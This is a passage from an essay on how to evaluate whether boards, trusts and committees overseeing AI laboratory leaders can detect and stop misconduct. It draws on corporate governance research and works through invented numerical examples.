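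The closest existing practice is the outside board review. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets the governance code for listed companies, recommends one at least every three years for 350 of the largest. Under the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), the reviewer should have full access to board papers, watch meetings and meet directors individually. The FRC doubts that a questionnaire can reveal how directors deal with one another. But the board's chair selects the reviewer and agrees the scope, which is unsuitable if the chair is the leader or his friend. The independent directors should then hire and pay the reviewer instead.

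### Reading the documents

The evaluator first reads the charter, bylaws and contracts and writes down who appoints the members of the checking body, who pays them, who gives them information and who can abolish the body. If their information comes from a company secretary whom the leader can dismiss, she lists the leader as its source. If an answer is in an agreement that the company won't show her, she leaves that answer blank instead of assuming the best.

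A single word can change what a description of a check means. NDTV Profit says that Anthropic's trust elects directors to a majority of the board's "authorised seats", which include empty ones. A reader who skips "authorised" would conclude that these directors could always outvote the others, but they couldn't while one of their seats was empty in 2026.

She could ask the same questions about the independent committees that six AI companies promised in September 2026. According to *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), from the news agency Report, these committees will oversee auditors and safety teams from "within or alongside" the companies' boards. She needs to know who can replace the directors on a committee within the board, or who can end the contract of a committee alongside it.

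Yoshino and Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, give a stricter list in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). They want overseers who make binding decisions, choose their own members and have money that the company can't take back. They also want published decisions and standards that the company can't change for convenience. These features resemble those of their own board. The list leaves out access to the company's internal records, so the evaluator should add that.

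### Asking when the leader lost

To find out how a body uses the powers its documents give it, the evaluator asks for the last three times the leader wanted something and didn't get it. A useful answer includes the date, the proposal, what he gave up, and what happened to the person who opposed him. If he hasn't lost in five years, he may have been right every time, or he may have proposed only what he knew would pass, so she also asks which proposals he withdrew after someone objected.

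Outsiders miss many of these defeats. For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held large stakes. Four chief executives left during the period, and the boards had clearly forced out at least two of them, which nobody could have learned from public information. An evaluator who relies on press releases may therefore think a board weaker than it is. She needs minutes that record the objections and the reasons for each decision, as the FRC recommends, because a list of resolutions won't show who disagreed with whom.

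Former members can fill in what the minutes omit, but they have reasons to be discreet. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, argue that directors who resign want to protect their shares, their business relationships and their chances of joining other boards. They found that directors tended to give vague reasons, or none, when the company was doing badly and would continue to. *The dark side of outside directors* reports that companies were more likely to correct their accounts or face a securities fraud lawsuit after a director left unexpectedly. These findings don't prove that a particular director left to escape a scandal, but they are good reasons to call her and ask why she left.

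The company should first release former members from any promise of silence. The evaluator then interviews each one alone about particular events: what she requested and never received, when and from whom she learned of a failed test, and which subjects she stopped raising. Because former members can hold grudges, the evaluator compares their accounts with one another and with the records.

### Rehearsing a crisis

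Suppose the independent directors agree to a rehearsal without knowing the date. At five o'clock on a Friday, the evaluator sends them a mock test record that contradicts what the leader told them that week about a model due for release on Monday. She times how long they take to reach their own lawyer, get the original record without going through the leader's staff, and gather enough members to vote. On Saturday she adds to the scenario that 200 employees are threatening to leave and that an investor has offered them jobs. By Sunday evening the directors should have a statement they could defend and have reached an interim leader by phone. Most of these tasks will be easy for a board that has already prepared to dismiss a leader.

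A rehearsal can reveal practical problems, such as nobody having the lawyer's phone number. But a director loses nothing by being brave in an exercise, so the evaluator has to judge from her past actions whether she would defy a leader who has been her friend for twenty years.

The flow of information to the directors is easier to test. With the independent directors' consent, the evaluator can put ten mock safety reports into the usual channels over a year and count how many reach the directors intact. If four arrive, her best estimate is that the directors hear of 40% of such problems. Because ten reports are a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. She also needs someone on hand to call off the exercise before anybody responds to a mock report by shutting down a real system.

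### Signs of failure

Some signs that a check is failing are visible without a rehearsal. The FRC lists several for ordinary boards, including a dominant chief executive, short notice, poor papers, and managers who want approval more than debate. For a check on a leader, four signs deserve particular attention, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
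|---|---|---|
| Briefings arrive the night before a decision | The tests finished late | Whether good news also arrives late |
| A seat stays empty for months | Suitable people are scarce | Who gains from the vacancy, and whether anyone has approached a candidate |
| A report has gaps and nobody explains them | The missing text is a trade secret | Whether the members can read the full version, and whether the gaps hide unfavourable findings |
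| The minutes record no disagreement | Members settle disputes before they meet | Early drafts, emails and withdrawn proposals |

Evaluators can easily misread a lack of disagreement, because boards seldom disagree with a chief executive. In the Israeli minutes, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found disagreement only 2.5% of the time. If a healthy board disagrees at that rate, and its decisions are independent, it has a 36% chance of going 40 decisions without a disagreement, so a run of that length is little evidence of a problem. The chance of going 200 decisions without one is about 0.6%, so a run that long needs an explanation.

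Directors' questions are a better sign than their votes that a board is doing its job. In 63% of the meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive. At that rate, a board has only about a 0.3% chance of going six meetings in a row without doing any of these. But managers offered the directors just one option on 99% of the issues, so the evaluator should also ask when the members were last given a second option. These rates are only a rough guide, because they come from Israeli companies with a large state shareholder, which may differ from a founder's laboratory.

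### Multiplying the four requirements

The evaluator can then put a rough number on each of the four requirements. In an invented example, a leader commits 100 serious breaches. His board learns of 40 and objects to 20 of them. It has the power to stop four of those 20, and the leader undoes two of the four stops, so the board has stopped two of the 100 breaches for good.

| Version of the board | Learns of | Objects to | Can stop | Stops that survive | Breaches prevented |
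|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Twice the information | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Four times the power | 40% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Both changes | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The product of the four figures for the original board is close to zero, even though each looks respectable on its own. Power is the best one to improve first because it is the lowest. But even a board that could stop everything it objected to would prevent only 10% of breaches if the other three stayed the same.

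In practice, the four figures affect one another. A leader may hide more from a board that can stop him. If raising the board's power to 80% led him to halve what it learned, the board would prevent 4% of breaches instead of 8%. But members may object more often when objecting works, and a leader may not attempt a breach he expects them to stop. The multiplication leaves out this deterrent effect, which could be a strong check's main benefit.

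Errors in the four figures also multiply, so an evaluator who overestimates each by a quarter will get a result nearly two and a half times the true value. She should use the calculation to find the weakest requirement and not quote the final percentage as a forecast.

### Independent directors and the conduct of chief executives

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of what affects these figures. In a meta-analysis of 135 studies, Neville, Byron and colleagues found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct, though the link was weaker in more corrupt countries. One of the researchers wrote in an article for Lehigh College of Business that independence on the audit committee, which examines the company's books, mattered more than independence on the whole board. This fits the arithmetic, since members of an audit committee see records that other directors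 don't. But these links don't prove that independent directors prevent misconduct, because honest chief executives may be more willing to have them.

Who was in charge when a director joined also matters. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied listed American companies from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, 47% of directors had joined after the chief executive took office. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker. The link was also weaker when more independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. The study's measure of dismissal is crude, since it includes every chief executive who left before the age of 60, and the study covers poor performance, not misconduct.

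*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014) found that fraud was more likely when the chief executive had appointed more of the senior managers and directors. The company was also slower to detect the fraud and less likely to dismiss the chief executive for it. Shared schools and former employers mostly made no clear difference to detection or dismissal. An independent audit committee was the only one of the usual safeguards that helped offset the effect of the appointments.

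An evaluator can therefore learn something by counting the members who arrived under the current leader. If a company's founder still runs it, every member arrived under him, so the count doesn't help and she has to ask who chose each member. *Board Structure and Monitoring* suggests that who chooses the members matters. When American stock exchanges required more independence in the early 2000s, companies that had to change their boards became more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor results. Making the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, independent made a difference even where the board was already independent, and a larger one where the chief executive had sat on the committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive's sister, who is also a founder, sits on the nominating committee.

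Coles and colleagues used the same rule change and reached a less encouraging conclusion. Companies that had to add independent directors did so under a sitting chief executive, and boards with more directors appointed this way generally monitored less. The two results are hard to reconcile, and an evaluator shouldn't treat a recent batch of independent appointments as proof that a board monitors well.

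She should also repeat the test, because a check that passed when the laboratory was small may fail after its most successful year. In *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2019), Graham, Kim and Leary followed companies from 1918 to 2011 and found that boards became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially after strong results.

Even a willing board may struggle to show that the leader was responsible for wrongdoing. Chief executives are five times as likely to lose their jobs over personal misconduct, such as an affair with a subordinate, as over financial fraud, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*. *Personal Scandals Sink CEOs More Often Than Financial Misconduct* (Greenhalgh, 2025) reports that about half of those caught up in financial scandals kept their jobs. Aaron Hill, who led the research, says that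 a chief executive can blame other people for fraud. A leader who gives a false safety briefing can likewise say that his staff misinformed him. Boards also opened an independent investigation in only 55% of the incidents of chief executive misconduct in one survey (Posner, 2016). The evaluator should pick a past briefing and see whether anyone can establish what the leader knew when he gave it.

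### Two checks with one source

A company may answer doubts about one check by adding another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a safety committee and an outside reviewer, and each catches half of all serious breaches. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of serious breaches.

Now suppose both depend on the same head of testing, who stays silent about 40% of breaches. When he speaks, each check succeeds five times in six. Each still catches half of all breaches, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, and looks as good as before. But the chance that both fail is

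0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)² ≈ 42%.

A third check of the same kind would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%, compared with 12.5% if all three were independent. Adding more committees cannot bring the rate below 40% while the head of testing remains their only source.

The evaluator can find out whether two checks depend on the same source by tracing each one's information back to the person who first recorded it. If both lead to the same employee, the company should give one of them separate access to the test records. Letting employees report to either body without the other knowing would also help.

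The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out a similar problem in guarding nuclear material, where every extra guard adds to the chance that one of them is helping terrorists. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force also makes it possible to require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Extra overseers can likewise be useful if the company changes how they work, for example by requiring someone from each body to be present when the head of testing opens the original results.

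### The cost of stopping too much

A check can also fail by blocking good decisions. Suppose a leader makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are bad, and a check blocks 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. These numbers are invented too, and they describe a fairly accurate check. It blocks 16 bad decisions and 98 good ones, so only 14% of the decisions it blocks are bad.

The check may still be worthwhile. It does more good than harm if preventing one bad decision outweighs about six wrongful stops, and releasing a dangerous model could easily be that bad. But staff who see that six out of seven stops are wrongful will start looking for ways around the check, and the leader will have plenty of examples to cite when he asks the board to abolish it.

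A narrow remit reduces the problem. Suppose 100 of the decisions are hard to reverse, and ten of those are bad. If the check covers only those 100, it stops eight bad decisions and nine good ones, so nearly half of its stops are right. It never examines the other ten bad decisions, but the company can reverse those. Corporate Board Member's *Is Board Independence Overrated?* gives some support for this approach, citing the law professor Usha Rodrigues, who thinks independent directors are useful for particular tasks, such as blocking deals in which the chief executive serves himself.

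If the remit has to stay broad, a second reviewer can check the first one's stops instead. Suppose she examines all 114 and upholds seven in eight of the right ones but only one in seven of the wrong ones. That leaves 14 of each, so half of the remaining stops are right, but the company has let through two bad decisions that the first reviewer had caught. The second reviewer needs to see the original evidence, or she will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

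Opponents of strong checks reasonably object that they cause delay. If each of the 98 wrongful stops lasts two weeks, good decisions are delayed by a total of 196 weeks, and some of those decisions may be security repairs. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) warns companies that use AI that "one of the biggest risks to organizations is moving too slowly". This is the opinion of a firm that sells advice, and the same article argues that good governance speeds companies up. But according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warns its investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

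Delay matters more if a less scrupulous rival gains from it. Anthropic gave this as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges, and some of the four companies cite conditions that depend on competitors. The argument may well be right, but every laboratory can make it about the others. It also applies far more to speed than to honesty, because a leader loses no time to rivals by telling his directors the truth about a test.

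The objection that nobody elected the overseers is harder to answer. A former justice of California's Supreme Court joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. He may be an excellent choice, but the public had no say in it, and people who would benefit from a model that the trust's directors held back could not remove him. Nobody elected the leader either, as Amodei has said of himself, but that doesn't give the trustees a mandate. They need much less of a mandate to stop a leader from deceiving his directors than to decide how fast a technology should develop.
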